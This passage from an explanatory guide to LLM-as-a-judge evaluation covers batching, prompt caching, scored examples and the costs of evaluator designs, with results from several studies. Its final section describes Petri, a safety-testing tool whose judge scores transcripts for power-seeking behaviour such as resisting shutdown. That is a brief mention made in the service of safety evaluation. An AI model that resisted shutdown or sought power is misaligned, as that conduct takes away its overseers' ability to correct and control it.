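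Batching made Llama include more studies in the four reviews where relevant studies were rare, and far fewer in the one where they made up about half. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a moderate share of each batch. This would resemble the batch bias in BatchEval, but the evidence is weak because only one review was balanced.

Researchers estimating how common a topic is on social media, or developers comparing two systems' average scores, can tolerate unstable verdicts if the changes cancel out, but they don't always. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, the small Gemma model flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it scored them one at a time and 31% when it scored them in batches, although its AUROC was slightly higher in batches. Anyone who needs a percentage should therefore check it against single-item scoring.

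When individual verdicts have consequences, the designer should know how often they change. A simple test, which needs no human labels, is to score a few hundred items in random batches, score them again in new random batches, and count the decisions that differ between the two runs and from single-item scoring. Rescoring the same batches with only the items' identifiers changed gives a baseline for comparison.

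### Cached prefixes

If cost is the only reason to batch, prompt caching often makes it possible to score items separately and still save most of the money. Many providers store the model's processing of a prompt's opening and charge less when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Xie and Alanwar compare the costs with a formula that uses the number of tokens in the shared instructions (S), the number in an item (L), the batch size (k) and the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price (c). The table shows the cost per item in normal-price input tokens, with an example for S = 1,000, L = 100, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

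| Method | Cost per item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single items, no cache | S + L | 1,100 |
| Single items, cached instructions | cS + L | 200 |
| Batches, no cache | S/k + L | 140 |
| Batches, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 104 |

In this example, caching alone saves about 94% as much as uncached batches would. Scoring single items with a cache is cheaper than scoring uncached batches when c is less than 1/k. At c = 0.1, this holds for batches of fewer than ten items. The formula leaves out output tokens and the cost of storing the instructions for the first time.

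The cache works only if all the shared text comes before the item. A closing line such as "Reply with the number only" has to move above the item, and the opening must be identical in every call, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also advises. If several summaries of one article are being scored, the article can also go in the shared opening.

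According to Xie and Alanwar, Anthropic and OpenAI (from GPT-5.6 onwards) charge at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, but the shared text must be at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model, so short prompts may not qualify. People who run a model on their own hardware can reuse an opening of any length with almost no extra computation.

Many providers also discount large jobs that can wait, often under the name "batch processing". The program submits many separate prompts and collects the results later. Each prompt can still contain a single item, so this saves money without letting one item influence another.

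## Scored examples in the prompt

A model scoring a batch can compare the items with each other, but it isn't given their correct scores. A scored example is an item included in the prompt with its correct score, usually one that people gave it. Researchers call using such examples in-context learning because the model picks up a pattern from the prompt while its parameters stay the same.

### What an example adds to a criterion

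A designer can seldom write a criterion that covers every case between two scores. Take this invented summary, which a model has to rate for coherence from 1 to 5:

> The council closed the Mill Street bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks in it. The mayor grew up nearby. Repairs will take six weeks, and buses will use the ring road until then.

The sentence about the mayor interrupts an otherwise orderly account. If the criterion requires only that sentences follow from one another, it doesn't specify whether one stray sentence should lower the score by one point or two. The model might give 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, for a weighted score of 3.5.

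Now the designer adds one example, a summary of a different article. It also contains one stray sentence, and people scored it 3. The probabilities might shift to 0.8 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 4, which would lower the weighted score to 3.2. If people had scored the example 4, it could have raised the weighted score to 3.8.

Real annotations contain many such conventions. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), experts judged whether chatbots' answers agree with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One question was whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Three chatbots said yes and presented this as a rational use of resources. The experts labelled their answers "misaligned". They labelled the fourth chatbot's answer "partially aligned" because it supported targeted patrols under certain conditions and warned against racial profiling.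 Someone who had read only the definitions of the labels could easily have been more lenient with all four.

Examples also show how much of the scale the raters use. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, the four coherence examples happened to have scores between 0.7 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's scores clustered in the same range.

### An evaluator without a written criterion

Jain and colleagues' evaluator, ICE, gave GPT-3 a prompt with this structure, shown here with two examples instead of the usual four:

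```
Text: {article 1}
Summary: {summary 1}
Consistency: 1.0

Text: {article 2}
Summary: {summary 2}
Consistency: 0.67

Text: {article to be scored}
Summary: {summary to be scored}
Consistency:
```

After reading the scored examples, GPT-3 generated a score for the new summary at temperature 0. For relevance, a reference summary replaced the article in the prompt. For coherence and fluency, the prompt included neither an article nor a reference summary. GPT-3's context window could fit at most four examples when each included a full article.

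The study set aside 64 human-scored summaries from SummEval, 16 for each of four articles, and tried two ways of choosing one summary per article. Uniform sampling picks at random, so the examples tend to have typical scores. Stratified sampling divides the scale into four equal ranges and picks one example from each where possible.

They compared ICE with three automatic metrics. UniEval is a model trained to answer questions such as "Is this a coherent summary?", CTC measures how well the information in two texts matches, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings on the other 1,536 summaries.

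| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | – | 0.425 | – | 0.495 |
| BARTScore | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.345 | 0.357 |
| UniEval | 0.591 | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| ICE, uniform | 0.476 | 0.486 | 0.366 | 0.467 |
| ICE, stratified | 0.497 | 0.298 | 0.397 | 0.485 |

Four examples were enough to compete with specially trained metrics, though UniEval scored higher on coherence and fluency. Jain and colleagues claim the best results so far for consistency and relevance, but the relevance claim holds only by Kendall's τ (0.396 against 0.364 for CTC), which can reward tied scores.

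The examples can't have taught GPT-3 the whole task, because it came close to the weaker metrics with only one example, and more examples helped only for coherence and relevance. GPT-3 could apparently already use "coherence" and "fluency" in roughly their usual sense, and the examples mainly adjusted how it applied them. Three random sets of examples gave correlations that differed by at most about 0.07 on any criterion, but that is more than many of the gains that later papers report for a new method.

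ICE also ranked three summarisation systems in the same order as human raters, with GPT-3 first, whereas ROUGE and BARTScore put GPT-3 last. The evaluator was itself a version of GPT-3, so some of its agreement with the human raters could reflect a bias towards its own style.

### Adding examples to an evaluator with a criterion

Later evaluators usually have a written criterion. While comparing BatchEval with other methods, Yuan and colleagues tested what scored examples add to such a criterion. They added examples to Chiang and Lee's method, in which GPT-4 analyses each item before scoring it, and measured Pearson correlations on Topical-Chat.

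| Criterion | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 0.651 | 0.714 |
| Understandability | 0.649 | 0.603 |
| Naturalness | 0.656 | 0.679 |
| Coherence | 0.675 | 0.720 |
| Overall quality | 0.778 | 0.786 |
| Average | 0.682 | 0.700 |

The cost per item rose by a quarter, from $0.0686 to $0.0856. The small average gain combines clear improvements in engagingness and coherence with a decline in understandability.

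BatchEval reached 0.752 at $0.0529 per item. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of comparisons. Fixed examples give the model the same few points of reference in every call, so any peculiarity in them affects all the scores. In BatchEval, the other items in the batch change between rounds, so their peculiarities partly cancel out. Those items also need scores, so they don't add tokens just for illustration.

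The argument is sound but incomplete, because the neighbours in a batch have no human scores. They can show the model that one reply is better than another, but not what score people would have given either reply. Drawing new examples for each of the 20 scores that Chiang and Lee's method averages could also add variety, but this comparison didn't include it. Fixed examples have also become cheaper since then, because they can be stored in a cached prefix.

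### Frequent scores, recent scores and anchors

A model can copy the wrong pattern from its examples. Zhao and colleagues described two such errors in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). Majority label bias is the tendency to give the most frequent answer in the examples, and recency bias is the tendency to give the answer near the end of the prompt. If the examples were scored 5, 5, 5 and 2, in that order, majority label bias would push a new item's score towards 5, while recency bias would push it towards 2.

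Majority label bias can be useful if the examples have the same mix of scores as the items being evaluated. This explains why stratified sampling did worse than uniform sampling on consistency in Jain and colleagues' experiment, although it gave slightly higher Spearman correlations on the other three criteria. SummEval's scores are mostly high, and uniform sampling gave GPT-3 mostly high-scoring examples. Stratified sampling added low scores that are rare in the data, GPT-3 then moved its own scores towards the middle, and the correlation fell from 0.486 to 0.298.

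Balancing the examples over the scale is therefore not a safe default. Jain and colleagues recommend uniform sampling, but they acknowledge that the prompt may then contain no example of a bad item. That is a serious gap if the evaluator is meant to catch bad items. In that case, a designer could include a few low-scoring examples and check on human-scored items whether the model starts to give low scores too often.

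*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) reports what looks like recency bias in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. In one set-up, the model first graded several example essays and was shown the correct grade after each attempt, then graded the real essay. It graded too harshly when the examples ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best. Mixed orders that ended with an average essay worked less well for very good and very bad essays.

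If every prompt has the same examples in the same order, such a bias shifts many scores in the same direction, which can cause a student close to the pass mark to fail. Scoring each item twice, with the examples in opposite orders, and averaging the results should cancel part of the shift but doubles the number of calls.

Examples could also act as anchors, since the model sees their scores just before it produces its own. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of a visible verdict by having GPT-4.1 classify 219 messaging campaigns by whether they complied with the rules, then adding a wrong label to each prompt as if it came from an earlier evaluation. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 campaigns it had classified correctly without it. A warning to ignore the earlier label removed the loss of accuracy in this test, although a similar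 warning had failed with numerical scores.

In those prompts, however, the label belonged to the item being evaluated. Xie and Alanwar's batches offer closer evidence, since the model's earlier verdicts on other items affected its later ones, even though the prompt didn't present the earlier verdicts as correct. Scores that the prompt does present as correct may well have more influence. The designer wants some of that influence, but it does harm when an example's score is an outlier, so items on which several human raters agreed make safer examples.

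### Similar examples and boundary pairs

A designer can use the same examples for every item or have a program retrieve the scored items most similar to the new one. Kubesch and colleagues compared these approaches on 101 exam papers, each with two texts. Llama 3.3 70B always received the national grading rubric, which describes the requirements for each passing grade in detail. The table shows how well its final grades matched a human expert's. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and it penalises a large error much more than a small one.

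| Examples in the prompt | Weighted kappa | Same grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 20.8% |
| Most similar text | 0.48 | 30.8% |
| Four most similar texts | 0.47 | 27.9% |
| Seven most similar texts | 0.38 | 28.3% |
| The same best, average and worst text each time | 0.46 | 28.0% |

Examples helped, but one worked as well as four, and three fixed examples worked nearly as well as retrieved ones. Judging from the percentages, the rows cover different numbers of papers, from 78 for the single most similar text to 101 for no examples, so small differences between rows mean little. Even with the best of these prompts, the model gave the wrong final grade to more than two thirds of the papers.

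In the turn-by-turn set-up, retrieved example texts made grading worse because very good or very bad ones pulled the next grade towards their own. A fixed sequence of an excellent, an average and a failed text was more stable, with a kappa of 0.40.

Similarity has a further weakness in grading. A correct answer and a common misconception often use the same words, so the example that looks most like a new answer may deserve a different score. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, turn this into a method for choosing examples. Their program, GUIDE, looks for boundary pairs, meaning two answers that are very similar in wording but have different scores. It works as follows:

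1. GPT-4o-mini writes an explanation for each human-scored answer that doesn't already have one.
2. The program tries out sets of 4 to 16 examples and measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini grades other human-scored answers with each set. To improve the best set so far, it adds a similar answer with a neighbouring score, or swaps one in. A statistical model predicts which sets are worth testing, so that only 32 need a real test per round.
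3. Among equally accurate sets, the program keeps the one with more boundary pairs.
4. With the chosen set in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini writes new explanations for all the answers. For an answer that scored 1, it has to explain why the answer deserves neither a 0 nor a 2.
5. After five rounds, the program uses the final set for every new answer.

All the methods in the comparison gave GPT-4o-mini the full rubric. The plain baseline used the examples the experts had provided. BRIDGE, an earlier method, searches for sets of examples that lead to accurate scoring, without looking for boundaries. The figures are the share of answers given exactly the right score.

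| Answers | Plain baseline | BRIDGE | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 69% | 76% | 80% |
| Teacher education | 59% | 66% | 71% |

Most of the gain over the baseline comes from searching for a good set of examples, which BRIDGE also does. GUIDE's further gain is small in absolute terms, since the four chemistry tasks have roughly 140 test grades in total and 4 points are five or six grades. The choice of examples mattered far more than their presence on a set of physics answers without expert examples, where the baseline was right in 74% of cases, a random set of examples reached 75%, and GUIDE reached 92%.

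The search costs $5 to $8 per exam question, which is reasonable for a question that thousands of students will answer. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes ALLURE, a simpler related method that repeatedly adds examples from the cases where the evaluator's verdict was furthest off. A person can do the same by hand after reading the worst errors, but a prompt with only odd cases could distort the model's idea of the usual scores.

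### Examples with explanations

A score alone doesn't show the model which feature of the example earned it. If the prompt contains a summary with a stray sentence, an abrupt ending and a score of 3, either fault could have lowered the score. A one-sentence explanation would make the reason clear.

Explanations in scored examples may matter, though the evidence comes from an experiment by Huynh and colleagues that wasn't designed to test them. The original rubrics for three essay topics came with 10 to 18 scored essays, which they cut to one high-scoring, one medium-scoring and one low-scoring example. On the two topics where the examples had explanations, GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with human scores fell, from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687. On the third, where the examples had only scores, it rose from 0.629 to 0.644. The model may have lost useful information when explained examples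 were removed, whereas removing unexplained ones mostly shortened the prompt. But the third rubric was also the only one written for a specific task, which could also explain the difference.

GUIDE's explanations also rule out the neighbouring scores. But Chu and colleagues' comparison with BRIDGE changes both the explanations and the choice of examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

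### Examples alongside a detailed rubric

The essay-grading and GUIDE results show that examples can help even when the prompt contains a full rubric. A detailed rubric still leaves some judgements to the grader, such as how much supporting evidence is "sufficient", and well-chosen examples show how graders have made them.

The example has to illustrate the same judgement the model is asked to make, though. In Huynh and colleagues' essay experiments, the example essays answered the same writing prompt as the new essay, and raters had scored them by the same rubric. The researchers also tested examples on InFoBench, where each instruction has its own yes-or-no questions, so the examples answered different questions from the ones the model had to answer. Adding examples and context there changed the correlation only from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o, and from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama 3.1 70B.

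When the models instead gave one overall score under a general rubric, adding three examples raised the correlation from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama. Neither gain was statistically significant, but both fit the idea that examples help more with a broad criterion than with a narrow question that has an obvious answer.

These experiments used models well behind the best ones of late 2026. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* covers newer models, but its longer prompts combine examples with extra instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of the examples. Stronger models may need less help interpreting a rubric, but examples should remain useful for showing a particular group of raters' unwritten conventions, which can't be inferred from the rubric.

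### Dozens or hundreds of examples

Context windows have grown since GPT-3, so a prompt can now hold hundreds of short examples. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its scores changed between two runs. The scores became more consistent as the prompt included more examples, each with a score and reasons, until the improvement levelled off at 256 examples.

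In a second version, the additional examples contained only questions and answers, without scores or explanations, and were followed by four complete examples. Consistency hardly improved. Because the scores were missing too, this version doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

A more basic limitation is that a model wrote the scores and reasons in the examples. Song and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether the evaluations had improved, and it preferred those written with many examples. The experiment used no human ratings, so GPT-4o may have only become better at imitating one style of evaluation. If most of the examples had high scores, majority label bias alone could have made the results more consistent.

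An experiment in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gives better evidence about agreement with humans. Adding up to 80 training examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt improved the results only slightly. A statistical model that used the same training data to correct the evaluator's raw scores did clearly better. The experiment covered one small model and one random split of the data, but the result is plausible. A correction formula can use all 80 items to estimate that an evaluator scores, say, half a point too high, whereas a language model has to infer this from a very long prompt.

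Someone with 80 human-scored items is therefore better off keeping most of them out of the prompt. A few boundary cases can serve as examples, and others can help to draft the criterion or correct the evaluator's scores. The rest should be kept for testing, and they should share nothing with the examples that could reveal the right score. Jain and colleagues, for instance, removed every summary of their four example articles from the test set, including the 60 that never appeared in a prompt.

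## Comparisons of whole evaluators, and what each choice costs

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of an evaluator at a time. But a designer has to pick a complete evaluator, and one that works well on news summaries may fail on other texts. Three studies compared complete evaluators on research questions, code, and short ratings and answers.

### Seven methods on research questions

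Fujisaki and colleagues used their dataset of 312 research questions that GPT-4 had extracted from 104 papers. GPT-4 produced three questions per paper, using prompts of different quality so that the questions would range from poor to good. Two researchers and a graduate student then scored each question on problem, method and format.

GPT-4o scored the same questions using the seven early evaluators. Chiang and Lee's method had two versions, one with the explanation before the score and one with it after. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores.

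| Evaluator | Problem | Method | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Lee, analysis then score | 0.121 | 0.493 | 0.067 |
| Chiang and Lee, score then explanation | 0.110 | 0.281 | 0.139 |
| G-EVAL | 0.214 | 0.227 | 0.121 |
| CoAScore | −0.048 | 0.165 | −0.134 |
| BatchEval | 0.041 | 0.149 | 0.006 |
| Jain and colleagues | −0.096 | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| ChatGPT evaluator | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| AutoCalibrate | 0.120 | undefined | −0.031 |

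With the 217 questions that the researchers kept, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.13 in either direction. Only G-EVAL had a correlation above this range for the problem, and no evaluator was clearly above it for the format. Analysing before scoring was the only approach that reached a moderate correlation, and it did so only for the method.

The human scores may be part of the reason. With only three possible values, requiring two of the three annotators to agree is a weak filter. If three people chose among 0, 1 and 2 at random, at least two would agree on a given score for 78% of questions, and on both the problem and method scores for 60%. The researchers kept 69.5%, which is little evidence that the annotators shared a standard.

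Noise in human scores limits how well even a perfect evaluator can correlate with them. In test theory, the limit is the square root of the human scores' reliability. Reliability is the share of the scores' variance that reflects real differences between items. If it were 0.25, a perfect evaluator would reach a correlation of only 0.5.

The method scores must contain a real signal, because at least one evaluator reached a correlation of 0.493 with them. For the problem scores, the low correlations could come from poor evaluators, inconsistent annotators or both. The format scores presumably left little variation to predict, because two of the three extraction prompts told GPT-4 to use the required format and most questions probably had it.

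Fujisaki and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these evaluators agree with people. Their results show that high correlations on news summaries don't carry over to every task, but not that the earlier figures were wrong for news summaries.

### Why the comparison can't isolate one feature

The table does not show whether batches make an evaluator worse. The gap between BatchEval (0.149) and Chiang and Lee's method (0.493) could also come from differences in their evaluation steps, temperature or number of scores, which was three for BatchEval and 20 for Chiang and Lee's method.

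This comparison covers seven methods, but the six features in the first section's grid would allow 64 possible evaluators if each feature could only be present or absent. The features also don't fully determine the result. CoAScore and the ChatGPT evaluator have identical rows in the grid, yet their correlations for the method were 0.165 and 0.018.

The two versions of Chiang and Lee's approach give the cleanest comparison, since they differ mainly in whether the explanation comes before the score. Explaining first raised the correlation for the method from 0.281 to 0.493, a difference too large to be due to chance. It made almost no difference to the correlation for the problem and lowered it for the format.

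The paper behind that result names GPT-4o as the evaluator model, but the caption of a later table repeats the analysis-first figures and attributes them to GPT-4 Turbo. If only some of the rows came from GPT-4 Turbo, the methods would also differ in which model they used.

G-EVAL, BatchEval, CoAScore and the ChatGPT evaluator also misjudged many of the same questions on both the problem and the method, so averaging their scores would leave much of their error in place. Neither the length of the paper nor its year explained these shared mistakes.

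Both G-EVAL and the method of Chiang and Lee also seemed to score too generously. Fujisaki and colleagues hope that correcting this would improve the correlation, but the correction would have to lower the scores of bad questions more than those of good ones.

### Repeated trials with 20 scores

Fujisaki and colleagues tested the expectation that averaging 20 scores makes an evaluator's results more stable. They ran the ChatGPT evaluator, which draws one score, and Chiang and Lee's method, which draws 20, three times each at a temperature of 1. The correlations with human scores sometimes varied more between trials for the method that draws 20 scores.

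This is weak evidence against averaging. With only three trials, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured value. The two methods also use different prompts, and written reasoning tends to make scores less repeatable. A fair test would compare a single score with an average of 20 scores from the same prompt.

The result is still a useful warning that 20 scores don't guarantee a stable correlation. In the analysis-first version, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o performed about equally well, but GPT-4 Turbo's results varied less.

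### G-EVAL and BatchEval on code

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators on three programming tasks: translating code, writing code from a description, and summarising code. Each task had 150 responses from a range of code models. Two people scored every response from 1 to 5, and their scores had Spearman correlations of 0.74 to 0.83, so these labels are much more trustworthy than the ones for research questions.

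The study compared G-EVAL and BatchEval with a plain prompt, in which GPT-4o scores two qualities and then gives one overall score at temperature 0. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores. The last row shows the best result on each task among metrics that measure overlap with a reference text.

| Evaluator | Translation | Generation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.707 | 0.547 | 0.245 |
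| GPT-4o, G-EVAL | 0.690 | 0.607 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4o, BatchEval | 0.737 | 0.595 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, plain prompt | 0.624 | 0.664 | 0.177 |
| Best overlap metric | 0.313 | 0.671 | 0.485 |

G-EVAL and BatchEval raised the correlation on code generation by 0.060 and 0.048, respectively, and made little difference on the other tasks. With only 150 responses per task, even these gains could be partly due to chance. On every task, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V2.5 changed the correlation more than either method did, but it improved the correlation on only one.

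Here too, several things change at once. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o judges two separate qualities before giving the overall score, while in the G-EVAL version it gives the overall score first and its output is cut off after 20 tokens. Part of G-EVAL's gain from using 20 scores may therefore offset its loss from scoring first.

All the evaluators did badly at scoring code summaries, and one case suggests why. A model had described a function step by step, although the task was to state its purpose briefly. Human raters gave the summary an average of 2.75, but GPT-4o gave it a 5 and cited its coverage of every step. More scores from the same prompt would not fix this error, because the model applied the wrong standard for a good summary. An explicit rule against step-by-step accounts might fix it, but the study didn't test one.

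The study also had the evaluators pick the better of two responses, and it recommends scoring responses singly because the verdicts seemed to depend heavily on the order in which the responses appeared. But its figures for code translation conflict. BatchEval picked correctly 65.3% of the time across both orders, so it must have been right in both orders for at least 30.6% of pairs, yet the study reports the same verdict in both orders for only 21.3%. The program may have compared the labels "first" and "second" without allowing for the swap, in which case low agreement would be a sign of consistency.

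### Crossing the choices

A more informative design combines every option for one choice with every option for the others, so that some pairs of evaluators differ in only one choice. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used this design in October 2026 for *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. They tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on two kinds of task.

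In the first, the models rated how positive or toxic a sentence is. Ten people had rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, and 15 had rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity, from 1 to 7. The researchers combined each of the ten models with each of three prompts and four scales, which gave 120 evaluators for sentiment and 120 for toxicity. The scales ran from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100.

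The base prompt states only the task and the scale. The short prompt adds more detailed instructions and three scored examples, and the long prompt adds score descriptions, scoring principles, evaluation steps and more examples. The comparison therefore can't show whether the steps, the descriptions or the examples caused the difference.

After converting all scores to the scale from 1 to 7, the researchers calculated each evaluator's bias, its average score minus the average human score. The average size of this bias was only 0.11 points. The typical error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.49 points (0.37 for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity), because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low when the bias is calculated.

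The table shows how much the bias changed on average when only one choice changed.

| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity, without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Changing only the scale shifted the bias by up to 0.93 points, but that maximum comes from toxicity ratings on the scale from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points. On the −3 to 3 scale, a harmless sentence should get a −3, but 0 looks like the natural score for no toxicity, and a 0 converts to a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7. The models rated toxicity too high there by 0.31 points on average, and the longer prompts reduced this error.

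The finer scales did somewhat better. The typical error was 0.44 points on the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, compared with 0.55 on the other two. Part of this gain probably comes from less rounding. The human score is an average of ten or more ratings, so it can be a number like 2.4, which an evaluator limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 must miss by at least 0.4.

The long prompt reduced the typical error from 0.68 to 0.50 points for toxicity, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment. People disagree more about what counts as toxic, so toxicity needed more explanation. This fits the earlier evidence that a rubric helps when it contains information the model lacks.

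Whether an evaluator scored too high or too low depended mostly on the model. Changing the model reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of comparisons, while changing the scale or the prompt did so in 38% to 53%. But no model was best in every setting. GLM-5.3's scores agreed most closely with people's in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but ranked ninth in two others. Testing with only one prompt is therefore a poor way to identify the best evaluator model.

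Averaging across models helps more than averaging across prompts or scales because the models err in different directions. Compared with using one model, averaging three models with the same prompt and scale reduced bias by 28% on sentiment and 19% on toxicity. Allowing the prompts and scales to vary too increased the reductions to 37% and 35%. Most of the improvement came from adding the second model, and adding more than three helped little.

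### Accuracy and leniency

The second task was to decide whether an answer to a difficult exam question was correct. The ten models received 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The researchers tested each model with every combination of three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 evaluators.

The evaluators' average accuracy was 96.5%, but the reference verdicts came partly from the evaluators themselves. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the evaluators agreed on it, so an error shared by almost all of them would count as correct. The researchers resolved only the other 47 items by hand, and average accuracy on those was 64.4%.

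Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of an evaluator's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer rather than rejecting a correct one. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long prompt. The table shows the number of errors of each kind, calculated from the published totals. Each row covers 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | All errors | Leniency |
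|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 330 | 76 | 406 | 81.3% |
| Short | 283 | 103 | 386 | 73.3% |
| Long | 249 | 226 | 475 | 52.4% |

The long prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances but caused 150 wrong rejections, so it made the evaluators slightly less accurate overall. This is probably because it requires the model to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject a response with one critical error even if the final answer looks plausible. This is stricter than checking whether the answer matches the reference. As with G-EVAL's steps for coherence, the added instructions seem to have changed what the evaluator measures.

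Reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy (96.5% at the default level and 96.4% at the low one) or to leniency (69.2% and 66.9%). Verdicts differed between the two levels 2.0% of the time overall and 13.5% of the time on the 47 hard items. The study has no repeated runs with identical settings, so these differences may only be ordinary variation between runs.

The choice of evaluator model mattered most. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and two evaluators with different models disagreed on 36.5% of the hard items on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient because it was judging another Gemini model's answers, but the study included no answers from other companies' models for comparison.

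Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, and checking which kind of error the evaluator makes. This advice suits tasks like theirs, where the prompt supplies the correct answer or the quality being judged is familiar. But a longer prompt worked better in their own toxicity results and on BIGGEN-Bench.

### The cost per item

Fujisaki and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how many tokens an evaluator used and how well it agreed with people. Extra tokens still cost money, so a designer should work out the cost of each choice before adding it.

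Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens, an item takes 700, a score takes 5 and an explanation takes 150. A single score then needs 1,200 input tokens and 5 output tokens. The other options follow from the same numbers:

- Twenty sampled explanations, each with a score, produce 20 × 155 = 3,100 output tokens. The input stays at 1,200 tokens if the provider charges once for a prompt with 20 outputs, but rises to 24,000 if the program has to send the prompt 20 times.
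- In batches of ten, each item carries a tenth of the instructions, so it needs 50 + 700 = 750 input tokens per round. Five rounds take 3,750 input tokens and 5 × 155 = 775 output tokens.
- Five scored examples of 750 tokens each add 3,750 input tokens, for a total of 4,950.

Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. If an output token costs r times as much as an input token, and a cached token costs a fraction c of the normal price, then

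cost = new input + c × cached input + r × output

The table uses r = 5 as an example and c = 0.1, as in the earlier comparison of caching and batching. Costs are in units of one normal input token.

| Evaluator | Input | Output | Cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 1,200 | 5 | 1,225 | – |
| One explanation and score | 1,200 | 155 | 1,975 | – |
| 20 scores, prompt charged once | 1,200 | 100 | 1,700 | – |
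| 20 explanations, prompt charged once | 1,200 | 3,100 | 16,700 | – |
| 20 explanations in separate calls | 24,000 | 3,100 | 39,500 | 18,980 |
| Batches of ten, five rounds | 3,750 | 775 | 7,625 | – |
| Five scored examples, one score | 4,950 | 5 | 4,975 | 1,150 |

The dashes are there because 500 tokens of instructions fall just short of even the lowest minimum length for caching. Adding five examples makes the shared opening 4,250 tokens long, which is above the highest. With caching, an evaluator with five examples therefore costs slightly *less* than one without examples or caching. (The table leaves out any charge for storing the opening the first time.)

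Multiplying the figures in the table by the price of an input token converts them to money. At $1 per million input tokens, scoring 10,000 items would cost $12.25 with single scores, $76.25 with batches over five rounds and $167 with 20 explanations. Actual prices vary widely between models, and the comparison also depends on the ratio of output to input prices. If output tokens cost the same as input tokens, 20 explanations would cost 4,300 units and the batches 4,525, so batching would no longer save money.

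In the table's example, BatchEval costs less than half as much as 20 explanations, in line with the savings that Yuan and colleagues report, but almost four times as much as one explanation with a score. In the study on code, a plain prompt with one run did nearly as well on two of three tasks.

When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning can cost more than everything else, since providers usually charge for it as output. Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639 reasoning tokens on moral verdicts. At r = 5, these would add about 13,200 units to each score, bringing the cost of a single score close to that of 20 short explanations. Lowering the reasoning effort may therefore save more than shortening the prompt, and it did no measurable harm in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's classification task.

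Getting one score from each of three models would cost about 3,700 units if their prices were equal and they didn't reason at length. That is less than a quarter of the cost of 20 explanations from one model. Using three models can also reduce a bias that repeated scores from the same model do not.

### An evaluator from AI safety testing

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave in risky situations. An auditor model plays the user and simulates tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

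**Criteria and scale.** Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which documents the current version of Petri, lists 38 built-in criteria, each scored from 1 to 10. Safety Research's *Scorer*, which documents an earlier version, describes most of them in a single line. For example, "concerning" means that the model does something concretely concerning or dangerous. Such short definitions leave much to the judge model's interpretation, so the scores may depend heavily on which judge model a researcher chooses.

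Researchers can also write their own criteria. The example for power-seeking lists behaviours to include, such as resisting shutdown, and describes only scores 1 and 10. Yamauchi and colleagues' results suggest that describing the two ends of the scale is usually enough. Safety Research advises researchers to check any new criterion by reading a sample of transcripts and comparing the scores with their own judgement.

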